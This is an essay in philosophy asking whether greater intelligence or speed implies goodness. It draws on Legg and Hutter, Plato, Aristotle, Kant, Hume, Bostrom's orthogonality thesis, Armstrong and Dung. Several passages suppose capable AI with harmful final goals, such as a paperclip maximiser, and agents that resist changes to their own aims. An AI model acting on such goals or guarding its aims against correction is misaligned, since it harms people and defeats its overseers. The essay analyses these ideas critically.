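# Is a smarter or faster intelligence necessarily better?

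## What "smarter", "faster" and "better" mean

Whether a smarter or faster intelligence is necessarily better is a question in ethics, and partly in metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether understanding leads to goodness, and psychologists have looked for a connection between test scores and conduct. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently reopened the argument because people may build minds more capable than their own and would like to know what such minds would want. Much of the disagreement arises because "smarter", "faster" and "better" each have several meanings, and an answer that is right for one meaning can be wrong for another.

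Becoming smarter can make someone better at achieving their goals without making the outcome better for other people. Suppose a man who wants to poison his aunt takes a chemistry course and learns to make a poison that no coroner will find. He is now smarter, at least about chemistry, and much better at doing what he set out to do, but his aunt is in more danger. Another student in the course learns the same chemistry and uses it to become a pharmacist.

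Whether the poisoner is intelligent or merely clever depends on which of two competing definitions of intelligence we use. Under one of them, a really intelligent man would have seen that his aunt's death was a bad thing to want.

### Intelligence with and without reflection on aims

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or perhaps a machine. The poisoner wants the poison in order to kill his aunt, and he wants her dead in order to inherit. These are instrumental goals, as Häggström (2021) uses the term in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, because the poisoner wants them as means to something else. What he wants for its own sake is a final goal, or simply an aim.

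Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a goal the agent already has. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who considers an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. General intelligence is the broader human kind, which they say also includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. For example, someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether sand-counting is worth a lifetime, and give it up.

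The chemistry course made the poisoner more intelligent by the instrumental definition. His case is less clear by the general definition. He may be able to reflect on his plans, and may have done so at length and still gone ahead. Being able to examine an aim does not guarantee reaching a good conclusion about it. Häggström doubts that the general definition adds anything, since he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

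It is still practical to start from the instrumental notion, because defining "intelligent" to include good aims would not make the aunt any safer. Intelligence would then bring good aims by definition, but we would need another word for what her nephew learned, such as "ability", meaning how well an agent can achieve whatever it aims at.

### A measure of ability that leaves goodness out

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most exact version of the instrumental notion in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed about a century of psychologists' definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then turned it into a formula.

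An agent, π, and an environment, μ, take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess wins the coins. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time; with heavily biased coins a capable agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward that it can expect:

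$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the sum finite. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of its scores in all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

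$E$ is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low Υ because it plays chess superbly but is useless in nearly all other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards gets a higher Υ than Deep Blue.

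The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. No one can calculate Υ exactly, either, because no program computes $K$ in general. The part of Υ's formula most relevant to the relation between intelligence and goodness is $V$.

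$V$ adds up only the rewards that the environment gives. If someone rigs the coin game so that every right guess also gives a stranger an electric shock, the agent's score doesn't change. If the reward is for the shocks themselves, the agent that learns soonest how to shock people scores highest. The weight in front of $V$ depends on how long a description the environment needs, not on whether anything decent happens there.

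Legg and Hutter concede that it would be more accurate to put the reward in a separate goal system than in the environment. They are wary of giving the agent full control of its own rewards, because it could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. Wherever the reward comes from, something other than the agent's intelligence determines what counts as success.

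### One quantity or many

Υ is a single number, but the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence can never be reduced to one. He thinks a mind is a bundle of many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He points out that nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel, he writes, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. A pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic.

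He has a point about the animals. Legg and Hutter get one number only by choosing weights, and they admit that the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length, can change which of two agents ranks higher. People are easier to compare because their scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, so someone who is good at verbal puzzles tends to be good at spatial ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this common element *g*. But *g* is based on correlations among humans, so it gives no basis for ranking an octopus.

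The objection is weaker against comparisons between a mind and an improved version of itself. Häggström, who agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, defines an increase in intelligence as a gain on at least one of them and a loss on none. This definition doesn't rank the human against the squirrel, which seems right, but it does count the poisoner as more intelligent after his course than before, as long as none of his other mental abilities got worse.

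Kelly could instead rely on another of his claims, that no mind can be best at everything and that every design involves trade-offs. If he is right, minds may rarely improve in one ability without getting worse in another, and we will usually have to specify what a "smarter" mind is smarter at. But he offers this as an engineering maxim and doesn't support it with measurements of minds.

### Speed, quality and the number of minds

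Quality of thought is how good a solution a mind can find, however long it takes. Speed of thought is how much thinking of a given quality a mind does per unit of outside time, the time on an external clock. Subjective time is the amount of thought or experience the mind goes through. A mind running at a thousand times human speed goes through about two years and nine months of subjective time in one outside day.

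Legg and Hutter's measure does not include speed in this sense. The agent and environment take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent moves, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second each. Legg and Hutter leave speed out deliberately. They reject definitions such as Ray Kurzweil's, which includes the best use of limited time and resources, and they accept that an absurdly large look-up table would be intelligent if it performed well. Their formula does give higher scores to agents that learn in fewer rounds, but this rewards learning from little evidence, which a slow thinker may also do well.

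In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far outdo a human one, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it is not necessarily faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and one can improve it by adding more or organising them better.

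Faster thinking and more thinkers are easy to confuse. One chemist who thinks a thousand times faster than normal gets through as many hours of thought per day as a thousand chemists who think at the normal rate. If the job splits into a thousand separate calculations, the thousand chemists can finish as soon as the fast one. If every step needs the result of the step before, only one of the thousand can work at a time, so the fast chemist finishes much sooner.

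Speed and quality are harder to separate. Humans can work through any computation by hand, one step at a time, given enough paper and patience. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion page on the same chapter, raises the question of whether a higher-quality mind is then anything more than a very fast one. With unlimited time the difference does shrink, and even blind trial and error will eventually solve many problems. But a person working by hand needs the right procedure first, and more time does not provide it. A dog's mind run at enormous speed, to borrow the writer Vernor Vinge's example, would presumably still have a dog's thoughts. Time in the outside world is also never unlimited, and Kelly stresses that all computation is equivalent only when time doesn't matter.

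### Better for whom, and by what standard

More ability is better for the poisoner's aims almost by definition, since ability is the power to achieve them, but it is worse for his aunt. Whether it is better for the world as a whole depends on everyone's gains and losses, including his, and in this case the losses clearly outweigh the gains. Understanding chemistry may also have intrinsic value, which is value for its own sake, as opposed to the instrumental value of what one can do with it. Someone could believe that and still wish that the poisoner had never learned chemistry.

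"Better for the agent" can mean that the agent achieves more of its aims or that it is better off. Häggström's example of wholehearted dedication is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next shot of heroin. With more ability, he would get more heroin, which would serve his aim but harm him.

Müller and Cannon imagine a very intelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go, and ask why it should not come to believe that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström replies that if "better" means "wins more games", the claim is false, and a very intelligent machine would be right to reject it. Any other verdict needs a standard that does not depend on the machine's goal. For a companion claim, that killing all humans has negative utility, he considers two such standards, the number of violations of the Ten Commandments and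 the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. A clever machine could apply either standard accurately and yet might be indifferent to the result.

If moral realism is right, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and one of these yardsticks may be the correct one. A sufficiently intelligent mind might discover those moral truths without caring about them. Motivational internalists think it would have to care at least a little, because sincerely judging that an act is right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that many philosophers accept internalism only under a condition, for instance that the person is psychologically normal or practically rational. A strange enough mind might not meet the condition, and even if it had the motivation, stronger ones might override it.

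### "Necessarily", "usually" and "other things equal"

Legg and Hutter describe a game that shows why the definitions of "smarter" and "better" matter. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player answers yes, he gets the note. If he answers no, the questioner keeps it. The questioner then moves on to the next note. A sensible player works this out within a few rounds and answers yes from then on. He does not know that the questioner will shoot him if he answers yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who never spotted the pattern might happen to answer no in that round and survive.

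The sharper player is not necessarily better off, because a single table with a gun is a counterexample. Whether he is *usually* better off depends on how many questioners carry guns. If one in a thousand does, he comes out ahead at the other 999 tables, with close to 200 dollars where someone who answers at random averages 100. Other things equal, he is better off, because sharpness counts in his favour and only something else, such as a hidden gun, can outweigh it. That last claim is very hard to refute, but it leaves open how often other things are equal.

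"Usually better" does not imply "better on average" either, because a rare loss can be large enough to outweigh many small gains. Over a thousand tables, the sharp players collect roughly 100,000 dollars more than the random ones. But at the armed table the sharp player certainly dies, while the random player dies half the time. For anyone who values a life at more than about 200,000 dollars, playing sharply is therefore better at nearly every table but worse on average.

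Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This rules out only a necessary link between intelligence and aims. As Dung points out, someone could fully accept the thesis and still hold that a very intelligent mind would very likely have decent aims. Evidence that clever people generally behave well would not refute the thesis either, though it might be reassuring.

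## Cleverness and goodness in Plato, Aristotle and Kant

Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis needs an argument that a person who understands enough must come to have good aims. The classic one is in *Protagoras* (Plato, 1925, English translation), written about 2,400 years ago. In this dialogue, Plato's teacher Socrates debates Protagoras, a sophist, or travelling teacher who charged young men a fee to make them better. The argument runs from page 352 to page 358 in the standard numbering, which comes from a sixteenth-century edition.

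### Nobody errs knowingly

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that knowledge governs a person's actions, and that someone who has learned what is good and what is bad will never act against that knowledge. Most people, he says, have a lower opinion of knowledge (352b). They think a man can have it and still obey his temper, appetites or fears, which drag the knowledge about like a slave. Protagoras agrees with Socrates, since he teaches wisdom for a living and can hardly disparage it.

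By *Protagoras* 358, Socrates' listeners have agreed to two premises. The first is that the pleasant is good and the painful bad, provided that we count later pleasures and pains as well as immediate ones. The second is that everyone pursues what they think is best, so nobody willingly pursues what he thinks is bad or, when forced to choose between two evils, picks the one he thinks is greater. It follows that anyone who knows of a better course and is free to take it will take it, and that anyone who takes the worse course must have mistaken it for the better one. All wrongdoing is then a kind of ignorance, by which Socrates means false opinion about things that matter. Philosophers call this view Socratic intellectualism. If it is right, a mind that knew enough about good and bad could not do wrong on purpose.

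The second premise would give this result on its own, whatever goodness consists in. But "best" has to mean best for somebody, and the pleasures and pains that Socrates weighs are the agent's own. A nephew who wants to poison his aunt thinks that her death would be best for him. To show that he is mistaken, Socrates needs murder to be bad for the murderer, and in this dialogue he establishes that with far too little argument. At 358b he asks whether all actions that aim at a pleasant and painless life are honourable, and everyone agrees. He soon uses the same equations to argue that going to war is honourable, hence good, hence pleasant, so the coward who stays at home must not know that it is pleasant. Many people who have survived wars would deny that it is. Taken literally, the premise agreed at 358b also makes the poisoning honourable, as long as the nephew enjoys his life afterwards.

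### Why the best natures go worst

Plato (1930), in *Republic*, spends most of ten books trying to close the gap between cleverness and goodness by arguing that injustice ruins the unjust man's soul. The same work is pessimistic about gifted children. Socrates admires philosophers, and has to explain why most of the ones people meet are scoundrels and the rest are useless. At 491b he blames their gifts. He says that courage, self-control, quickness to learn and a good memory all tend to ruin the person who has them, as do good looks, money, strength and a well-connected family.

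Plato argues by analogy with plants and animals. In the wrong soil or season, a more vigorous seed falls further short of what it could have been. Similarly, he says at 491e, a bad education makes the most gifted souls turn out worse than ordinary ones. Great crimes come from strong natures spoiled by their upbringing, and a weak nature never does anything great, good or bad. At 495b he adds that the people who do cities the most harm are of the same type as those who do them the most good.

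He also describes how the spoiling happens. His example is a boy who is clever, brave, tall, handsome and rich, lives in an important city, and leads the other boys in everything. His relatives and neighbours can see that he will be powerful, so they flatter him early in order to use him later. Crowds in the assembly and the theatre teach him what to admire by roaring at it. He comes to believe that he could manage the affairs of all the Greeks, and the barbarians as well. If somebody quietly tells him that he has no sense and must work like a slave to get some, he is unlikely to listen. If he does listen, the friends who stand to lose his services will do anything to stop him. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, thinks Plato probably had in mind the Athenian politician Alcibiades, who was present at the argument with Protagoras.

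In the next book, at 518e to 519a, Socrates compares intelligence to eyesight. He says intelligence never loses its power, but does good or harm depending on which way it faces. People called bad but smart see very keenly whatever interests them, and the keener their sight, the more harm they do. If someone had freed the same soul in childhood from gluttony and similar pleasures, it would have seen better things just as sharply.

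This is compatible with Socrates' view that wrongdoing is ignorance, because the smart bad man still lacks knowledge of the good. Ordinary ability doesn't supply that knowledge, and without it, greater ability only lets him do more damage. The evidence is thin, consisting of an example from farming and, if Shorey is right, one Athenian. A drowsy watchman can burn down a granary, so the claim that feeble natures never do great harm is surely wrong.

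### Getting it wrong on purpose

If goodness is a form of knowledge, it should resemble other forms of knowledge. Plato (1926) follows that idea to an embarrassing conclusion in *Hippias Minor*. Hippias, another sophist, maintains that Homer's Achilles is honest and simple while Odysseus is a wily liar, and that honest men and liars are opposites.

Socrates gives the example of three times seven hundred. Hippias is excellent at arithmetic, so he can give either the right answer or a wrong one better than anyone. An ignorant man trying to lie might say 2,100 by accident, whereas Hippias could give a wrong answer every time. The best liar about arithmetic is therefore also the best truth-teller about it, and the same is true in geometry and astronomy. Hippias replies that Achilles says false things only unintentionally, while Odysseus does so deliberately. Socrates says that in that case Odysseus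 is the better man. Hippias is appalled, and points out that the law is much harder on people who do wrong deliberately.

Socrates defends himself with a long run of examples, from 373c to 375c. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster. The same holds for a wrestler who lets his opponent throw him, a singer who goes out of tune deliberately, an archer who means to miss and a doctor who means to harm the patient. From there the argument goes as follows:

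1. In every skill, the person who does badly on purpose is better than the person who can't help it.
2. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
3. So the abler and wiser soul is the more just one.
4. When the abler soul does wrong, it does so on purpose. The weaker soul does wrong because it can't help it.
5. A good man is a man with a good soul, and the abler soul is the better one.
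6. So the man who does wrong on purpose is the good man.

Hippias says that he cannot agree, and Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either.

The argument goes wrong at 375d, in its second step, which treats justice as a skill. A skill can be used for either of two opposite results. Someone who poisons a person on purpose is a better chemist than someone who does it by mixing up the jars, because we judge chemists by what they *can* do. But whether a man is just depends on what he chooses to do, so someone who could easily keep his promises but prefers not to isn't just. Socrates only offers Hippias the options that justice is power, knowledge or both. Hippias could have added "and wanting to be fair", but he agrees. After that, "a better soul" can shift from meaning a more capable soul to meaning a morally better one.

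Socrates also qualifies his conclusion. At 376b he says that the man who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man," is the good man. His argument with Protagoras implies that there is no such man. A good runner may lose on purpose because he wants something more than winning, such as a bribe or a happy child. But a man who knows what is best, all things considered, has no further desire that could give him a reason to act against it. On this reading, the conclusion is true of nobody, and knowledge of the good is the one skill that its owner never has a motive to misuse. Stefou's *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* defends the dialogue on similar grounds, arguing that the just man refuses to do injustice precisely because he does not want to do it. Socrates never explains the "if", and readers who reject Socratic intellectualism will find it less reassuring.

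### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle resolves the paradox in Book VI, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that in an art, a person who errs willingly is preferable to one who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the reverse is true. Practical wisdom is therefore not an art, and Aristotle has to explain what it is instead.

In Book VI, chapter 12 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle contrasts practical wisdom with cleverness, the ability to do whatever leads to a goal we have set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but it is mere smartness if the goal is bad. Legg and Hutter set out to measure something very close to cleverness, since their formula also takes the goal as given. Practical wisdom is the capacity to reason truly about what is good or bad for human beings, and to act on it. It concerns the good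 life in general, not just one part of it, such as health. It requires cleverness, because good intentions aren't enough to find the means, but it also requires virtue, which makes us aim at the right goal.

Aristotle thinks a bad man can't have practical wisdom and use it for bad ends. Reasoning about action starts from a premise of the form "since what is best is such and such" and works down to what to do now, and wickedness distorts that premise. In chapter 5 he notes that pleasure and pain spoil a man's judgement about what to do, but not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. This would explain how someone can be an excellent geometer and a bad man. However well the bad man reasons from his false premise, the result isn't practical wisdom. In chapter 9 he allows that a bad man who gets what he set out to get has in one sense deliberated correctly, though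 what he has got is a great evil.

Suppose a skilled negotiator works for a man whose factory has contaminated a village's wells. He wants the families to sign away their claims before the test results come out. She finds out which families are behind on the rent, visits them first, and gets every family to sign for a tenth of what a court would have awarded. Aristotle would call her clever but not practically wise, because deliberating well about how to live would have meant turning the client down.

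This verdict is easy to accept if she thinks the purpose of life is to close deals, since then her starting point is wrong. It is harder to accept if she knows the job is vile and takes it for the fee, because then she seems to know everything a wise negotiator knows. One reply is that she can't really see that the job is vile, or she would have refused it. But this comes close to making it true by definition that nobody can misuse practical wisdom, because we stop calling it practical wisdom as soon as someone misuses it. The other reply is that she does know better and gives in to the money, which Socrates said could not happen.

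Aristotle thinks that a bad character makes people worse at seeing what is worth doing, which is a claim about people and not just about words. He also thinks that good character depends on reason. Children and animals can be brave or gentle by nature, but without reason these dispositions do harm, just as a strong man who can't see will fall heavily. In chapter 13 he concludes that Socrates was right to say the virtues require practical wisdom, but wrong to say they are simply forms of it. Intelligence doesn't produce practical wisdom early, either. He says in chapter 8 that young people become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes time to gain.

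### Kant's scoundrel

Immanuel Kant begins the first section of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that nothing is good without qualification except a good will (4:393 in the standard edition). Understanding, wit and judgement are good for many purposes, as are courage and determination, but they can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is bad. On the next page he extends this to moderation, self-control and calm reflection, which the ancients had praised highly. A scoundrel's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and also more detestable in our eyes, than he would be without it. A calm poisoner, for example, is less likely than a nervous one to make a mistake or confess.

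Kant writes that the instructions a doctor needs to cure a man and those a poisoner needs to kill him are of equal worth as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly (4:415). He also doubts that a sharp mind makes its owner happy. He remarks that the more a cultivated reason devotes itself to enjoying life, the further the person gets from real contentment (4:395).

People who think that ability is morally neutral can cite all of this. Their opponents can cite Kant too, because he holds that reason itself yields the moral law. At 4:421 he tells us to act only on a principle that we could also will as a universal law. The nephew's principle fails this test because his plan depends on his aunt trusting what her relatives pour for her, and no aunt would do so if every heir were a poisoner. A being with reason and no desires that pull against it would always follow the law, and Kant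 says at 4:414 that the word "ought" would not apply to such a being.

Kant means more by "reason" than cleverness. Wit and understanding help a person find the means to an end. Practical reason also includes judging whether to adopt the end, and Kant doesn't think this takes much wit. He says in the Groundwork (4:404) that ordinary people need no science or philosophy to know what they must do to be honest and good. So on his view, being cleverer doesn't bring anyone closer to a good will. Modern Kantians and moral realists still argue about whether a very capable mind must also have reason in this broader sense.

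### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The standard objection to Socrates is that people often know what is best and do something else. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia* in Greek. For example, a man with a job interview at nine may order a sixth pint at midnight while readily admitting that it's stupid. If knowing what is best doesn't stop him from drinking, it is hard to see why it should stop a much smarter mind from being dishonest.

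Socrates raises the objection himself at 352d, and begins his reply by asking what is wrong with giving in to food, drink or sex. He thinks people will admit that the wrong lies in the disease and poverty that follow, not in the momentary pleasure, and that these are bad because they are painful. Surgery and hard training, likewise, are good because of their later benefits, though they hurt at the time. If nobody can name any good apart from pleasure or any evil apart from pain, "good" and "pleasant" name the same thing, and we can substitute one for the other. People usually say that a man does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him. With the substitution, he does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him. Socrates calls this ridiculous at 355d, since everyone admits that the good is too small to be worth the bad. The man has taken a larger evil in exchange for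 a smaller good, which nobody would do knowingly.

So he must have misjudged the sizes. Things look bigger close up, and Socrates thinks the same is true of pleasures and pains. Suppose the pint will bring 5 units of pleasure and the ruined interview 50 units of pain. At midnight, the 50 may look like 3. The drinker lacks an art of measurement that corrects for distance, and that art is a kind of knowledge. Socrates therefore concludes that "being overcome by pleasure" is ignorance of the worst kind (357e). He adds that Protagoras and his colleagues claim to cure this ignorance, and he blames people who are too stingy to pay them for their own troubles.

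This reply depends heavily on the assumption that there is only one kind of good. If the interview would bring more of exactly the same good as the pint, choosing the pint would look like a miscalculation. But if beer at midnight has something that a career doesn't, the drinker may judge correctly that the interview matters more and still want what it can't give him. The comparison with eyesight is also a problem for the reply, because a distant tower still looks small to someone who knows exactly how tall it is. Socrates says at 356d that the art of measurement would take away the appearance's power, but the dispute between him and his critics is precisely about whether the drinker will act on the measurement or on the appearance.

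Aristotle tries a compromise in Book VII of the *Ethics*. He says the weak-willed man has knowledge in roughly the way a drunk has the verses of Empedocles, which he can recite correctly without being guided by them. This is a plausible account of someone who is already drunk and orders another drink. It is less convincing for people who give in soberly, after thinking it over, such as a negotiator who can explain exactly why the job is wrong while she writes out the invoice.

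## Would a smarter mind come to want what is good?

Socrates, Aristotle and Kant all thought that reason helps to settle what a person ought to want. David Hume disagreed. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason discovers what is true and which means lead to which ends, while the ends themselves come from desire. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, that preference may be monstrous, but it isn't a mistake that greater intelligence would correct.

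If Hume is right, making a mind smarter improves its beliefs and plans but gives it no reason to replace its deepest desires with better ones. The orthogonality thesis extends this idea to every kind of mind.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures the orthogonality thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. By intelligence he means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to reach a goal. Each point on the graph is a mind, and he claims that nearly all of these minds could exist. One brilliant mind wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Another, now the stock example, wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible.

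Such minds seem absurd to most people, and Bostrom thinks this is because the minds we know are human. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant bug would. Someone who expects every clever mind to see the appeal of kindness may be making the same mistake.

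The thesis has exceptions. A dim mind may not have enough memory for a complicated aim, and a clever mind that badly wants to be stupid won't stay clever for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any aim, except those that refer to the agent's own intelligence and those so complicated that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down. These exceptions don't support the hope that intelligence brings decency, since a wicked aim can be short and need not mention intelligence.

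Hume's theory supports the thesis, but the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, might move people to act without any desire. Bostrom argues that even then, an agent might have desires strong enough to override such a belief, or might be extremely intelligent and never form it. He adds that an agent might even be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

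Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains normally, except for those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would rather have surgery without anaesthetic next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he suffers like anybody else. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but points out that the man may still be an excellent planner. So the thesis allows that a fully rational being would want only good things. It claims only that a being can be very able without being rational in that way, and a being with bad aims is dangerous because it is able.

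### Possible, likely and lasting

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people argue for one claim and then rely on a stronger one. Bostrom's arguments show that a capable mind need not have decent aims, but people go on to treat hostile AI as likely. The objection is fair, because showing that something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. To predict what a smarter mind would do, we also need to know how much ability tells us about aims in practice, and whether a mind would keep an odd aim as it got smarter.

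Armstrong first argues that a capable mind could have any given goal, G. Theorists have described an agent called AIXI that would maximise any reward signal about as well as any agent could. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But if such an agent had goal G, it could try to design a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would also pursue G. Anyone who says that a capable mind with goal G cannot exist has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail too.

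That does sound extraordinary if G is making paperclips, but a determined opponent could accept it. If every mind clever enough to see moral truths comes to act on them, every such project would produce a machine that abandons G once it is clever enough. The thought experiment shows how much the opponent has to believe, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Armstrong's argument from oracles is harder to rebut. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone adopted a certain plan. An agent of ordinary ability that wants G could ask an oracle about each plan and pick the one that leads to the most G. Together they would be extremely capable and still want G, even if G were something harmful, such as poisoning a relative. To rule this out, an opponent of the thesis has to claim that nobody could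 ever build an oracle, or that it would refuse to answer such an agent. A refusal would mean that the oracle had decent aims of its own, and the opponent would have to prove that it would have them.

For practical purposes, Armstrong relies on a weaker thesis, that high intelligence barely constrains what an agent wants. He points to the variety of human motives, citing saints, serial killers, firefighters, foot fetishists and people in the past who enjoyed public executions. He adds that people will do almost any task at gunpoint or for a salary, from filling in forms to bombing villages, without becoming any more or less intelligent. These examples show that human motives vary widely, but not that they are equally common at every level of intelligence, so ability could still be a weak clue to someone's aims.

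He then considers the claim that all superintelligent minds would end up with much the same aims, and suspects that it appeals to people because of how it is worded. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, but "all very efficient algorithms would carry out the same task" sounds silly. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. And if getting smarter did tend to change an agent's aims, agents that saw this coming would try to prevent it, so the claim holds only if they nearly always fail.

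People sometimes object that designers will probably fail to give a machine the aims they intend. Armstrong accepts that they may, but random errors would presumably make machines' aims more varied instead of making them all converge.

### From moral truth to good conduct

The best-known argument on the other side combines moral realism with motivational internalism. It has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
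2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would know them.
3. Anyone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. This motive prevails over her other motives.

If all four are true, a sufficiently intelligent mind does what it ought to do. Häggström, who is sceptical, calls a similar set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He observes that they would describe a benign universe, where the laws of nature guarantee that anything intelligent enough will work for the good.

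One argument for the first premise is that some moral claims seem about as certain as anything we believe. Torturing a child for fun is wrong, and would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. One argument against the premise is that informed people still disagree about many moral questions. Another is that there is no generally accepted account of what sort of fact makes a moral claim true. Evolution might also have given us strong moral convictions whether or not they matched any facts. Certainty is weak evidence for realism, because people who reject realism can be equally certain. Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects it and is as sure as any realist that one mustn't stomp on babies.

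The second premise is attractive because finding out what is true is one of the main uses of intelligence. But moral truths might be unlike other truths. No instrument can show that a moral theory is wrong in the way that a collapsed bridge eventually shows an engineer that a theory of bridges is wrong. A clever mind might also never look for moral truths. A paperclip maker that has to deal with people needs to know what they *think* is right so that it can predict them, but it could master this without ever asking whether they are correct.

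Ordinary speech gives the third premise some support. If a man announces that he ought to give up meat and then orders a steak without reluctance, we suspect that he didn't mean it. But a woman with severe depression may know that she ought to ring her mother and still feel no inclination to do it. Cases like hers are one reason many internalists accept the link only under certain conditions.

The fourth premise has the least support. Many internalists accept that a stronger motive can outweigh a moral one, as happens whenever people give in to temptation. This can also happen without any weakness of will. If the poisoner feels slightly moved to spare his aunt but has a strong, steady desire for her money, he can calmly act on the stronger desire. So it would not be enough for a defender to reply that temptation is a human defect that a better mind would not have.

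Philosophers who specialise in these questions are divided. Dung reports figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism, while 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism. The survey did not ask about the view that moral truths exist but nobody can know them, a view that Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

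Accepting the argument requires accepting both realism and internalism, and the published totals don't show how many respondents accept both. They imply only that the share is between about 7% and 41%. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, it would be about 27%, but Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make it smaller. The survey does show that someone can reject the argument without holding an eccentric view, though it doesn't establish who is right.

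### The professor who doesn't care

Dung thinks the argument fails even if we grant the strongest form of internalism. His reason involves the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but is completely unmoved by it.

Suppose a professor has written the best paper in the field on the duty to rescue strangers. On her way to collect a prize for it, she walks past a child drowning in a pond because she doesn't want to ruin her new shoes. At dinner, she explains that she ought to have saved the child, gives the three strongest arguments for that conclusion, and answers the standard objections to each. The example requires only that someone like her could exist; real ethics professors may behave no worse than other people.

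An externalist thinks that the amoralist knows what she ought to do and doesn't care. A strong internalist thinks that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation, so he says that she isn't making a real moral judgement. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such people use "ought" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call obligatory". Others say that the amoralist lacks real competence with the word.

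Dung points out that these are claims about what to call the professor's remark. Internalism is a thesis about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how a clever agent will behave. Even if nothing the professor has ever said counts as a moral judgement, the child will still drown. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that the machine wasn't being sincere, which Dung remarks isn't comforting.

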